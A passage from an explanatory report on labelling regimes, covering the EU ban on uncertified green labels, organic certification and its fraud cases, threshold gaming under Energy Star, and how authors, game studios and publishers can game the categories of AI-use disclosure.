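An honest novelist who had thrown the drafts away would also lose, while a cheat with faked drafts might win. The rule also raises the chance of exposure only if somebody asks for the evidence.

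### Europe's ban on unaudited green labels

The European Union has decided that penalties for false sustainability labels are not enough. From 27 September 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) allows a company to display a sustainability label only if a public authority established it or if it is based on a certification scheme. The rule covers any voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics.

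A certification scheme must publish its terms and involve third-party verification. It must also meet four conditions:

- It is open, on fair terms, to every trader who is willing and able to comply.
- Its owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and other interested parties.
- It has procedures for dealing with breaches, including suspending or withdrawing the label.
- A third party that is independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader monitors compliance.

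The directive's preamble says that credible labels let consumers choose greener products and let honest companies compete on equal terms. But the campaign group European Environmental Bureau reports in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels had very weak verification or none.

The banned practice is blacklisted as unlawful in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that a label was false or that it influenced anyone. It only has to check whether a proper scheme backs the label, which is much easier than investigating a factory.

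The ban applies to labels but not to every green claim. A company can still print a specific claim without going to a certifier, for example that it made the packaging entirely with renewable energy, but an authority can ask for the evidence later. The EU thus requires checks beforehand for logos, which shoppers take in at a glance, and relies on penalties afterwards for specific claims.

Gros (2026) objects in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies can no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove their claims are true. The objection is stronger for statements than for logos, since a company that wants a logo can join a certified scheme.

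Gros calls the plan one-legged because a second law, the Green Claims Directive, was supposed to require proof. The proposal would have made companies submit evidence to national verifiers before using an environmental claim, according to Fashion Dive. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. It objected to an amendment that would have extended the rules to 30 million very small businesses, and Hogan Lovells reports that Italy then withdrew its support. The Commission has not formally withdrawn the proposal, according to CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive*, and the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* notes that the Commission's 2026 work programme still listed it as pending.

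Other complaints are about the pace of change. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) confirms that there is no transition period, even for goods already on the shelves, although sellers can cover a banned label with a sticker. Worthington found in *Are businesses prepared for the EU’s ban on non-certified Sustainability Labels?* that many businesses and scheme owners had not started to prepare. The European Environmental Bureau complains that too many governments are late in passing the necessary national laws. The ban has been in force for barely ten weeks, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

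Most human-made labels would fail these conditions. Nobody monitors authors who use the Authors Guild's seal. The British and Canadian schemes accept only their own members. Winston AI owns its badge and audits the websites that display it, but the Commission says the owner and the monitor must be separate legal entities.

The directive probably doesn't cover most of these labels. The Commission has said that whether it covers "vegan" labels depends on the context and on how the average consumer understands them. A "human-made" seal that only described how somebody wrote the book probably would not be covered, but one that promised to protect writers' livelihoods might be, because the directive's examples of social characteristics include adequate wages.

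### Which laws reach a false human-made label?

General consumer law does cover false AI-use labels. The EU's rules on misleading claims cover a product's main characteristics and list method of manufacture among them. American law has no such list, but the FTC's test is broad enough to include a false statement about who wrote a book.

In both places, the authority has to show that the label was likely to affect what people buy. A defence lawyer could cite Abel and Johnson, who found that readers offered no more for a story when they thought a person had written it. The authority could point to the Kickstarter projects that lost funds after disclosing AI use, or ask why the author used a seal if not to influence buyers. The authority would probably win, but arguing the point would take time.

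New AI laws mostly address failures to disclose AI use. The EU's AI Act requires people to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains. The text rule has exceptions for human review and editorial responsibility, and it would cover few novels. Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI advertisements, with fines of up to $3,000 (Stanciuc, *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*, 2026).

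Trademark law protects a seal from copying, but only the seal's owner can enforce the trademark. Some owners may not even be offering certification in the legal sense. Gleanmark found that only four of ten American applications to register names containing phrases like "certified human" were for certification marks, while the other six were for ordinary trademarks. A rival novelist could sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, but would have to show that one dishonest book among many thousands was likely to hurt their own sales.

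No regulator appears to have penalised anyone yet for a false human-made label on a book, song or picture. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, says only that FTC enforcement "could" provide some additional checks.

One British case is close to a false AI-use label. An advertisement offered boots "handmade by Henry", who was said to be closing his business and gave a lifetime guarantee on his craftsmanship. Osborne Clarke reports that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) understood the pictures of Henry to be AI-generated and found that he did not exist. The ASA asked the advertiser, named in the ruling as "Person(s) Unknown", for evidence, got no reply and upheld all four of its objections.

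### Why are lone creators harder to deter?

Companies ignore regulators too, but unlike Henry, they have an address where regulators can reach them. Euro Car Parks, a British parking firm, ignored seven attempts by the CMA to get an answer, including a hand-delivered letter. According to A&O Shearman's *CMA Issues First Fine Under New Direct Consumer Enforcement Powers*, it responded only when the CMA formally warned it of a fine, and the CMA then fined it almost £500,000.

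Someone caught making a false claim may be unable to pay the penalty. A court could fine Vanguard many times what it had earned from one fund because Vanguard had plenty of other income, but a novelist with modest savings can't lose more than those savings, however large the fine. Small fines don't solve the problem either. In the earlier example, a false seal earned an author $6,000, so a single $3,000 fine would leave the author ahead even if exposure were certain.

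Pursuing individual creators is also a poor use of a regulator's time. The European Commission expects national authorities to prioritise the most serious breaches, and a false seal on a single novel will rarely be among them. Ten thousand false seals could together do as much harm as one dishonest fund, but an authority would need ten thousand cases to deal with them.

Readers and publishers can act faster than regulators, as the case of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* shows. In March 2026 a Reddit thread questioned whether AI had written the book, and a two-hour YouTube video accusing Ballard of using AI quickly passed a million views, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). Hachette withdrew the British edition and cancelled the American one that month, before any court or regulator had examined the evidence. Ballard denies using AI and blames an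 editor. If that is true, the wrong person was punished. The threat is also uneven, because a self-published author has no publisher to lose and an obscure one is unlikely to attract as much attention.

Regulators could instead hold shops responsible, as the FTC did with Kohl's and Walmart. Amazon, for example, is easy to find and can pay. If it faced a penalty for every false human-made seal on its pages, it would have a strong reason to ask authors for evidence before displaying a seal, or to ban the seals. The penalty would then work mainly by making the shop check beforehand.

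## What did organic certification achieve, and what did it cost?

Over about 30 years, American organic food went from unchecked promises to mandatory checks before sale. This history is the nearest precedent for human-made labels because "organic" is also a claim about how something was made.

### Carrots that didn't look right

In 1988 the owner of a Californian health food shop grew suspicious of his organic carrots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dubious Roots*, Claris Ritter, who worked for an organic broker, made an unannounced visit to the firm that had packed them and found empty bags from a big grower that produced no organic carrots. The packer insisted that his carrots were organic, saying that the farmers, whom he interviewed once a year, had told him so.

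California had passed an organic labelling law in 1980 but had no procedure for enforcing it, Scowcroft (2015) recalls in *From the organic history book*. He had just become director of California Certified Organic Farmers, a growers' group, when a packer was selling large quantities of carrots as organic. The organic trade was so small that its members knew one another, and nobody they knew could have grown that many carrots at that time of year. The group hired a lawyer to press the state to act and took the story to a newspaper. Inspectors visited, and the packer went out of business.

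Some farmers were already paying for outside checks. Scowcroft's group began certifying farms in 1973, and by about 2000 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counted at least 49 certifiers. But their standards differed, and only about half the states had any law on organic labels. Iowa let farmers qualify by signing an affidavit, much as the Authors Guild does with writers now. Companies that made food from several organic ingredients faced disputes between certifiers over whose standard applied.

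Producers asked for a single national standard, and Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990. USDA's first draft of the rules, in 1997, drew more than 275,000 comments, most of them objecting that it was weaker than the standards the industry already used. The final rules took effect in October 2002, 12 years after the Act.

### What does a certifier check?

A farm seeking organic certification first writes a plan for growing its crops or raising its animals. The *Certification Manual* (2026) of Oregon Tilth, a non-profit certifier, requires the plan to list every substance the farm uses, from fertiliser to livestock medicine. Crop land must have gone three years without banned substances. Once the certifier has approved the plan, an inspector visits every site, then returns each year to compare the farm's practice and records with the plan. Oregon Tilth also makes surprise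 visits each year to 5% of its clients under the American standard.

Laboratory tests play a smaller part. The federal rules in eCFR's *Inspection and testing of agricultural products to be sold or labeled* require a certifier to test samples each year from at least 5% of the farms and food businesses it certifies, at its own expense. Farmers can't sell a crop as organic if it contains a banned pesticide at more than 5% of the level the law allows in ordinary food. At that rate, a farm can expect a test about once in 20 years. If certifiers chose farms at random, a farm that cheated would have a 70% chance of going seven years without a test.

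*Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2025), by the National Organic Standards Board, which advises USDA, reports that government auditors visited four certifiers in 2010 and found that none did the periodic tests required by the 1990 Act. A rule that certifiers test at least 5% of their certified operations each year took effect in 2013. Several people told the board that tests rarely find anything. That could mean that most farms are honest, or that certifiers test the wrong ones. Certifiers have a reason to choose farms that are cheap to reach, and one person told the board that his certifier's records showed tests of American clients but no foreign ones.

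Farms also choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier that expels a farm loses a customer. The Organic Trade Association's *Just the Facts, Please* argues in reply that false approvals would ruin a certifier, because it depends on its reputation across the whole industry. USDA also accredits and audits certifiers. Still, field experiments with auditors in other industries have shown that this conflict of interest is a reasonable concern.

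### Who pays, and who stays out?

Certification fees usually run from a few hundred dollars a year to several thousand, depending on the certifier and the size and complexity of the farm. In 2022 a federal programme refunded at least half, up to $500 a year for each category such as crops or livestock, according to the Organic Trade Association's *Organic Certification 101* (2022). A farm with a $1,200 fee and a $500 refund would pay $700, which is 7% of its sales if it sold $10,000 of vegetables. University advisers estimate that the fees are under 1% of operating costs for large Californian growers.

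Farms that sell less than $5,000 of organic food a year can declare their food organic without a certificate. They must still follow the growing rules, and they can't use the USDA seal.

Before the rules took effect, USDA predicted that some small farms and small certifiers would leave the industry. In California, certification was already much more common among large producers than small ones. Reliable counts of farms that have since left because of the cost are hard to find, partly because weeds or low prices may also contribute to a farmer's decision to give up a certificate. Commenters told the standards board that charging farms directly for their own tests could push out honest farms.

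Critics have also objected that farmers who avoid chemicals have to pay to prove it. *Building Trust in Organic* (Rundgren, 2007), a handbook for new certifiers, mentions the argument that farmers who use chemicals should have to declare them and bear the cost instead. The Authors Guild would prefer a similar rule for books, with compulsory labels on AI-generated ones.

### Did certification create the price premium?

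Organic food cost more than ordinary food well before the national rules. USDA documented premiums for several crops in the 1970s. A 1998 study found that fresh organic produce cost on average between 40% and 175% more in shops. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) put the markup at 5% or 6% for some produce and well over 100% for beef and other meats. Part of the markup pays for extra labour and lower yields.

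Sales of organic food grew from about $4 billion a year in the mid-1990s to nearly $48 billion in 2018, but analysts had forecast rapid growth before the rules existed. Milk purchases provide better evidence. The economists Kristin Kiesel and Sofia Villas-Boas found that the USDA seal made American shoppers more likely to choose organic milk. In choice experiments in six European countries, Meike Janssen and Ulrich Hamm found that shoppers would pay most for organic logos that they knew and believed to be strictly controlled. Many of those beliefs had little to do with how the schemes worked.

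The premium thus depends on a scheme's reputation for checking, which it can have without doing much checking. This helps the owners of honour-system seals and makes it less likely that readers will reward audited ones.

The benefit is easier to see in wholesale trade. By 2000, most large food processors and grain traders were already demanding certificates, so a farmer without one couldn't sell to them as organic. Organic grain often sold for twice the price of ordinary grain, which also gave sellers a reason to pass off ordinary grain as organic.

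### Randy Constant's impossible harvests

Randy Constant, a grain dealer from Missouri, ran the largest organic fraud known in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), he admitted selling at least $142,433,475 of grain from 2010 to 2017. More than 90% of the grain was falsely marketed as organic. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the country. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, so the farmers who bought it sold falsely labelled meat without knowing it.

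Constant had real certificates for real fields, and he told customers that his grain came from those fields. Much of it was ordinary grain that he had bought from other farmers. According to the Justice Department, an associate also often sprayed the certified land with chemicals banned in organic farming.

Others in the trade noticed early. Roseboro (2021) recalls that in 2007 a Nevada soybean processor found genetically modified beans, which can never be organic, in one of Constant's rail cars. A sample tested 20% genetically modified. Nevada's certifier investigated without result, and USDA did nothing. In 2012 a truckload tested as entirely genetically modified, and another certifier complained to USDA.

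Two years later, a grain trader bought two rail cars of suspiciously cheap organic corn to find out who was selling it. He reported Constant to USDA's organic office, which found no apparent violation and closed the case within weeks. The trader had meanwhile resold the corn as organic because it came with a valid certificate.

USDA's criminal investigators took up the case in 2014. Mark Kastel of the Cornucopia Institute, a watchdog group that helped the prosecutors, told The Counter that the investigation happened only because others in the industry had reported Constant. Competitors had argued that nobody could grow organic grain at his prices.

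The inspectors missed a mismatch they could have found without laboratory tests. Constant's corn sales in 2016 implied a harvest of about 1,300 bushels an acre, roughly ten times a plausible yield. His certificates covered land but did not limit how much grain he could sell under them. The Organic Trade Association conceded that this was a weakness, but argued that inspectors should already have been comparing sales with acreage. When one certifier suspended Constant's company in 2015, he got a new certificate from another without mentioning the suspension.

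A judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. That penalty would outweigh the profits of most frauds, but for years Constant had good reason to think that nobody would catch him.

### More genuine certificates, and some ships

Others also sold ordinary grain as organic. The broker Kent Anderson had his sister-in-law and a college friend pose as executives to get certificates for handling organic grain, according to Pfankuch of South Dakota News Watch. From 2012 to 2017 his companies bought about $46 million of ordinary grain and sold it as organic for about $71 million. Less than 3% of the grain they bought was organic. The court papers don't show how investigators caught him, but an inspector could have caught him by comparing his purchases with his sales.

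Imports were harder to check, because a cargo might pass through several countries and owners on its way to the United States. Q Costa Rica's *How Costa Rica exporter used fruit to cheat U.S. consumers* mentions a shipload of ordinary soybeans that sellers passed off as organic for an extra $4 million. *The Washington Post* uncovered that case in 2017 by following the shipping documents. That year, USDA's inspector general found that the department couldn't be sure anyone at American ports was checking the paperwork for organic imports. Many brokers and traders didn't need a certificate, so no certifier was looking at their books.

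### Has tighter enforcement worked?

USDA's *Strengthening Organic Enforcement* rule (2023) is meant to close these gaps and took full effect in March 2024. Most brokers, traders and importers must now be certified. Every organic shipment from abroad needs an electronic import certificate giving its origin and quantity. Inspectors must compare the quantities a business sells with what it grew or bought, and trace some products back to their source.

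The rules also made getting caught more expensive. Importers whose goods arrived without the right certificate used to be able to relabel them as ordinary food, losing little more than the organic premium. They have not had that option since October 2025, as Nichols (2025) explains in *Imports Arriving in the U.S. Without a Valid NOP Import Certificate*.

USDA has reported some early successes. Its *Organic Insider* (2026) describes how odd entries in import data led investigators to two companies that had imported products from China without certificates and sold them as organic. One couldn't show that its goods were organic. In another issue, *Organic Insider* reports that officials at the port of Long Beach turned away two shipments of pea protein totaling more than 21 tons. One had no valid import certificate, and the other tested positive for a banned substance.

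Those 21 tons would fill about a quarter of one rail car, and Constant's grain would have filled 3,600. The comparison is a little unfair, since pea protein costs far more than corn and some cheats may have stopped trying. USDA has published no estimate of how much false organic food still goes undetected. The organic programme received 755 complaints in 2025, compared with about 260 complaints and inquiries in the six months to March 2019. The increase could reflect more fraud or more people looking for it. Energy Star's administrators know more about their label because they can take products from shops and measure how many fail.

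Honest farms also bear part of the cost. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* describes worries about the rule's burden on farmers who already pay high certification fees.

### Farmers who inspect one another

A cheaper alternative is a participatory guarantee system, in which farmers, and sometimes their customers, inspect members' farms using a shared checklist. A local group then decides who may use its label. Members contribute mostly time rather than money. Brazil accepts these systems alongside ordinary certification. An American network called Certified Naturally Grown has relied largely on farmer-to-farmer inspections since 2002, but its members can't use the USDA seal unless they also get a federal certificate.

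Neighbours can know things that a visiting inspector doesn't, such as who owns a sprayer and when it was last used, but they may also be slow to report a friend. Both happened in Constant's case. Several of his business partners and customers had doubts about him years before his arrest, and some of them kept buying his grain.

Research on peer inspection mostly concerns its effects on farmers. Erin Nelson and colleagues, who studied organic markets in Mexico, found that it opened the label to small farmers who couldn't afford certification, but that it relied heavily on volunteers. Hardly anyone has compared how often peer-inspected and professionally certified farms break the rules, so there is a strong case that peer inspection makes the label more affordable but only a weak one that it is accurate.

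Writers already have something similar. A workshop group that reads a novel chapter by chapter over two years knows a good deal about who wrote it, and so does an editor who has argued with the author about the ending. They could sign the declaration alongside the author with little effort. A false declaration would then require several people to lie instead of one, although friends do sometimes lie for each other.

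### Can anyone inspect a manuscript like a field?

An organic inspector can visit a field unannounced while the crop is growing and take soil samples to test. Someone who certifies a book usually starts after the author has finished, when the evidence consists of drafts, files and the author's own account, and the author decides which of them to show. An audit of a book would therefore have less evidence to work with than an organic inspection, and organic inspections failed to catch Constant for years.

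The comparison of sales with acreage transfers better to AI-use labels. Nobody can write 40 novels a year unaided, so a certifier could identify someone who claimed to without reading the books. The Authors Guild's limit of ten titles a year already works this way. But the check catches only implausibly high output, so it would miss someone who generates one novel a year.

Organic buyers also had clues that readers lack. People who knew what organic corn costs to grow could see that Constant's prices were too low, and a cheap test could detect genetically modified soybeans. A novel generated in an afternoon can sell at the same price as one that took three years to write, so readers can't use price to tell them apart.

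The exemption for small sellers would cover a far larger share of the book trade than of organic farming. In the Authors Guild's survey of 2022 incomes, the median author earned about $2,000 from books. With a $5,000 threshold, most authors would still make unchecked declarations.

Organic certification also had a legal advantage. Since 2002, a farm with sales above the threshold has needed a certificate to call its crops organic, so it can't avoid the fee by printing its own seal. A novelist who thinks an audit costs too much can download a free badge or sign a declaration instead, and most readers won't know the difference.

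## How are the boundaries between label categories gamed?

A novelist may be able to call a partly generated book human-made without lying, because some schemes define "human-made" loosely enough to include it. Manufacturers have exploited the boundaries between label categories for decades, and economists can measure how they do it because manufacturers have to report a number for each product.

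### Refrigerators that only just pass

Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, compared the electricity use of full-size refrigerators offered in the United States from 2003 to 2011 with the legal maximum. To earn the Energy Star label, a refrigerator had to use 10% less than the maximum before 2004, 15% less until April 2008 and 20% less after that. Most models just met either the legal maximum or the Energy Star requirement, and few did much better. The EPA usually gave a year's notice before tightening the requirement, and manufacturers brought out models that met the new one within that year. Each time, models clustered at the new requirement instead of the old one.

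Certified refrigerators sold for 1% to 6% more, and Houde's earlier work found that shoppers would pay $16 to $75 for the label. If the legal limit for a model is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, a refrigerator that uses 400 (20% below the limit) gets the label and one that uses 405 (19% below) does not, though at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour the buyer saves only 75 cents a year. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to cut use from 405 to 400 kilowatt-hours and much less reason to cut it to 395.

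Carmakers do the same. Economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod studied American fuel-economy policies that work in steps. For example, a federal tax on inefficient cars is $1,000 for a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and zero for one rated at 22.5. The economists found more cars just on the favourable side of such cutoffs than just on the unfavourable side, and concluded that carmakers were adjusting their ratings to qualify for better treatment.

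### What does a cluster prove?

If manufacturers ignored the label, their products' ratings would spread fairly smoothly, because designs and customers vary. A cluster just past a cutoff, with a gap just before it, suggests that manufacturers aimed for the cutoff. A cheap component that happens to cut energy use by 15% could also produce a cluster, but it wouldn't explain why the refrigerators moved from 10% to 15% to 20% as the rule did.

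Designing a product to just meet a label's threshold isn't cheating, since a refrigerator redesigned to use 20% less electricity really does use less. But false figures would produce the same cluster of products at the threshold. To tell the two apart, someone has to measure the refrigerators again, as the DOE's laboratories did with Energy Star models. In *Cold case*, Goeschl (2019) applied forensic economics, which looks for traces of misconduct in data, to refrigerators with the EU energy label, because manufacturers certify their own efficiency figures for it. Some false figures were mistakes. Houde describes a few refrigerators that lost their label in 2010 because a problematic test procedure had led manufacturers to underestimate electricity use.

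AI-use labels seldom involve a number, so nobody can draw the same graph for most of them. Verify My Writing is an exception, since it gives its seal to manuscripts that score 95 or more on an AI detector. An author who scores 93 could reword a few passages and pay for another scan. If the company published its scores, a cluster at 95 and 96 would suggest that authors were doing this. Unlike the refrigerators, the reworded books might be no better, since an author can raise the score without writing any more of the book.

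### Where do AI rules draw the line?

Most AI rules depend on wording. The Authors Guild allows only a trifling amount of AI text in a book with its seal but gives no percentage. Its guidance instead distinguishes between types of use. Authors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar in individual words, but not to rewrite full sentences, add text or appreciably change it. The seal doesn't cover the title, table of contents or index, so AI may supply those.

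Outlining with AI is harder to classify. The Guild accepts it "only at a very high level", and considers a book outside the "spirit" of the scheme if AI developed its characters or plot, even if people wrote all the text. But authors warrant only that people wrote the text. Someone who took a plot from a chatbot and wrote every word themselves could sign and argue that the statement was true.

Amazon's rules depend on whether the author or an AI tool created the first version. Since 2023, Amazon has required people who self-publish books through its Kindle service to report "AI-generated" text, images and translations, meaning content that an AI tool created, even if the author edited it heavily afterwards. If the author created the content and used AI to refine or check it, or to brainstorm, the content is "AI-assisted" and the author needn't report it.

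The blogging site Medium counts writing as AI-generated only if AI produced most of it and the author changed little or nothing. The art site DeviantArt has a single label, for pictures created using AI tools. Gao and colleagues, who studied 40 platforms including these two, noted that no unified term exists for work that people and AI make together.

Academic conferences also differ in what they require authors to disclose. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) told authors to disclose any use of a language model in papers for its 2026 meeting, but its author guide called for a separate section only where the model had played a significant role. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, exempted writing and editing in its 2025 checklist and asked only about models that were an important or unusual part of the research method.

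Steam, the main online store for computer games, changed its AI disclosure rules in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that developers now have to disclose pre-generated AI content only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". The new wording, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, gives artwork, sound, narrative and translation as examples and excludes "efficiency gains" from AI tools built into development software. Developers must also disclose content that AI generates during play, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*.

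As of March 2026, public guidance from Valve, Steam's owner, still did not match its disclosure form. That guidance, *Content Survey*, defined pre-generated content as anything made with the help of AI tools during development, and named code as an example. A developer whose only AI use was a coding assistant would have to disclose it under the guidance but not under the form.

### Europe's line depends on the editor

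Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. Organisations and professionals who use AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These matters range from politics and public health to cultural and scientific developments open to public debate, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

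The EU's labelling rule for AI-generated text has a large exemption. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, publishers need no label if a human has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and a person or company takes responsibility for it. A newspaper can run an unlabelled article written entirely by a chatbot if an editor has properly reviewed it. Readers who assume from the missing label that a journalist wrote the article will be wrong.

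In July 2026 the European Commission published guidelines that interpret the exemption narrowly. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* reports that editors must review the substance of the content, including its facts, and that superficial or automated checks don't count. The public must be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility. Any substantive AI change after the editor signs off cancels the exemption. Standard editing is also an exception, and the Commission's examples of it include spelling and grammar correction.

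A voluntary code of practice, published in June, accompanies the law. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), publishers that sign it must use the EU's icon or an equivalent label. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes three versions of the icon: one for fully AI-generated content, one for partially modified content, and a basic AI marker that publishers can adapt. A publisher that doesn't want to disclose that its content is fully AI-generated can use the basic marker without saying anything false.

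### One novel, six answers

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a chapter-by-chapter outline and types a complete draft from it. The novelist then has the chatbot polish the prose and accepts its changes to one sentence in five.

| Scheme | What decides the category | Result for this novel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild seal | Whether AI added or appreciably changed more than a trifling amount of text | Not eligible |
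| Amazon | Whether a person or AI created the text before editing | "AI-assisted", nothing to report |
| Medium, if serialised there | Whether AI wrote most of it, with little editing | Not AI-generated |
| Not By AI badge | Whether the author estimates that people did 90% of the work | Depends on how the author counts |
| Steam, as the script of a game | Whether AI generated content that players see | Unclear |
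| EU text rule | Whether the text informs the public on matters of public interest | No label |

An author who counts every polished sentence as AI work gets a human share of 80%, which is too low for the Not By AI badge. But if the chatbot changed three words in each 15-word sentence it polished, counting only those words as AI work puts the AI share at 4% and the human share at 96%. Both figures might leave out the chatbot's outline.

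On Steam's form, developers state whether they used AI to "generate" content, and polishing a script with AI arguably isn't generating it. Valve's public guidance refers to content made "with the help of" AI, which would include the polished script. A research paper produced in the same way would need a disclosure at ICLR, but the NeurIPS checklist would have exempted the polishing.

### Moves open to a strategic producer

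Authors can sometimes get a better category by changing the order of work. Under Amazon's rules, a chapter drafted by a chatbot is AI-generated even if the author rewrites every sentence. If the author types a crude draft and the chatbot rewrites every sentence, the author can call the chapter AI-assisted, though it may contain far fewer of the author's own words. Authors gain little from this on Amazon, because shoppers never see the category. They gain more on Medium, which has barred AI-generated writing from its paid programme since 2024, and where an author can escape that category by editing more.

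Creators can also split a work so that AI does the parts the label doesn't cover. The Guild requires separate certification for a translation or an audiobook, and the seal must make clear which version it covers. A reader who sees the seal on a page selling the machine-narrated edition may still miss the distinction. A game studio can have AI design its characters and then pay an artist to repaint them, so players see no AI artwork. Valve locks a game's survey answers once it approves the game for release, and developers must contact its support staff to change them. A studio that adds AI artwork in a later update can therefore leave its old answers in place by not contacting Valve.

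Refrigerator makers could similarly choose a design with the Energy Star target in mind, because the energy allowance depended on a refrigerator's size, its freezer's position and whether it had an ice maker. Under the 2008 standard, 71% of certified models had ice makers, compared with 40% of uncertified ones. Some of that difference must come from demand, since richer households buy more certified models and more models with ice makers. Houde doesn't precisely separate the effect of demand from that of manufacturers' design choices.

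When labelling schemes compete, a producer can choose the one easiest to qualify for. The novelist above can't honestly use the Guild's seal but could put the Not By AI badge on the same book, using the more generous way of counting.

European publishers could try to game the editorial exemption by naming an editor who approves everything. An outsider could spot the extreme cases by comparing the number of articles approved with the hours worked, much as an organic inspector can compare a farm's sales with its acreage. An editor who approves 150 articles in an eight-hour day has just over three minutes for each, too little time to check many facts.

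### Gaming or honest confusion?

Journal editors also disagree about which AI uses authors must disclose. For *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025) interviewed 18 editors, 14 from journals about the education of health workers and four from general medical journals. The editors broadly agreed that authors should name the tool, describe the task and take responsibility for the result. They also agreed that authors must disclose substantial use, but they defined "substantial" differently. One called the distinction between superficial and substantive use "a very gray line" and also wondered what counts as generative AI. Nearly half didn't know how their own journal's submission system asked about AI use.

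Authors also get mixed signals about the consequences. All the editors described their journals as non-punitive, but one had seen colleagues say that a paper needed discussion because its authors had used AI, even though the journal promises on its form that ticking the AI box won't affect the decision. Another editor had noticed that disclosures had become much shorter since 2023 and 2024, and were often a single line about grammar or flow. Authors may have learned which wording causes no trouble, as Ans and colleagues also suspected, and be clustering at a safe phrase much as refrigerators cluster at 20%. It is also possible that they really do use AI mostly for grammar.

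Finding a journal's rule can take effort. Kelly and colleagues found that 28 of the 29 journals in their sample with an AI policy required disclosure. Eleven wanted it in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others wanted it in a cover letter or in several places, or did not specify where. One journal had changed publishers and still displayed the old publisher's policy.

The direction of the errors can help, roughly, to distinguish confusion from gaming. Confused people should sometimes declare too much, as some app developers did on Apple's privacy form, whereas a strategic producer errs only by declaring too little. Over-declaration seems to happen on Steam, where the new version of *Tomb Raider* carried an AI disclosure although the finished game's content was supposedly "human-crafted". *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI* points out that, if so, the studio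 had nothing it needed to disclose. The test is less reliable when people fear punishment, because a confused author who expects to be punished will also tend to declare too little.

### Is AI now too common to label?

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, thinks game stores should drop AI labels because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production". In June 2026 he called Valve's AI disclosure rule for Steam "really irresponsible" and compared the label to a scarlet letter that makes it much harder for a game to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Epic runs a store that competes with Steam, so Sweeney has a commercial interest in the argument. The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell disagree and think players should be told about AI use (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure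 labels for games*).

Sweeney is right about the trend. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) analyzes 63,600 games and reports that the share disclosing AI content rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. But shoppers learn the most from a yes-or-no label when half the products carry it. The standard measure of information is how much uncertainty an answer removes, and by that measure an accurate label on 49.9% of games gives about eight times as much information as one on 1.7%. At 99%, the label would give less information than it did in January 2024. Sweeney's argument may therefore become correct, but it wasn't in October 2026.

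A fair complaint about Steam's AI label is that it covers both a game with one AI-made banner and a game that AI generated almost entirely. Valve partly addresses this by asking developers to describe how they used AI, but *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) reports that phrases such as "AI assisted and reviewed" often deepen players' concerns. Games with a disclosure also get fewer positive reviews on average, but small studios account for most of the growth in disclosures, and their games may differ in other ways that affect reviews.

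Sasha Luccioni points out that software firms have built AI into everyday tools. This problem is most serious for labels that promise no AI at all, since a novelist who leaves the spelling checker on could break that promise. It is much less serious for Valve's new question, because a developer can usually say whether the artwork in the finished game came from an image generator. In a survey that Chen cites, 88.4% of people working in the games industry supported disclosure, but close to half disagreed with limiting it to content that players see.

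### Which lines can anyone check?

For some boundaries, outsiders can find evidence of whether a label is accurate. A researcher can observe whether a game calls an AI service during play. The EU rule requires the person responsible for an article to be identifiable, so anyone can check that this person exists, but not how carefully they read the article.

An auditor could check compliance with the Guild's ban on rewriting sentences by comparing the manuscript before and after polishing and counting the changed sentences. Amazon's categories depend on the order of drafting, which a version history would also show if the author had kept one and hadn't faked it. Without those files, verification depends on whether detectors can tell polished prose from generated prose.

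AI use in outlines and plots is much harder to check, because a person can read a chatbot's idea and type it out themselves. Usually only the chat log would reveal it. A percentage is even harder to check, since two honest people can look at the same log and get 80% and 96%.

### Would fewer categories help?

A label with a single cutoff gives producers little reason to go beyond it. Houde warns in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that pass-or-fail labels may crowd out high quality for this reason. More categories would reward further improvement, but they would also create more cutoffs for producers to cluster at.

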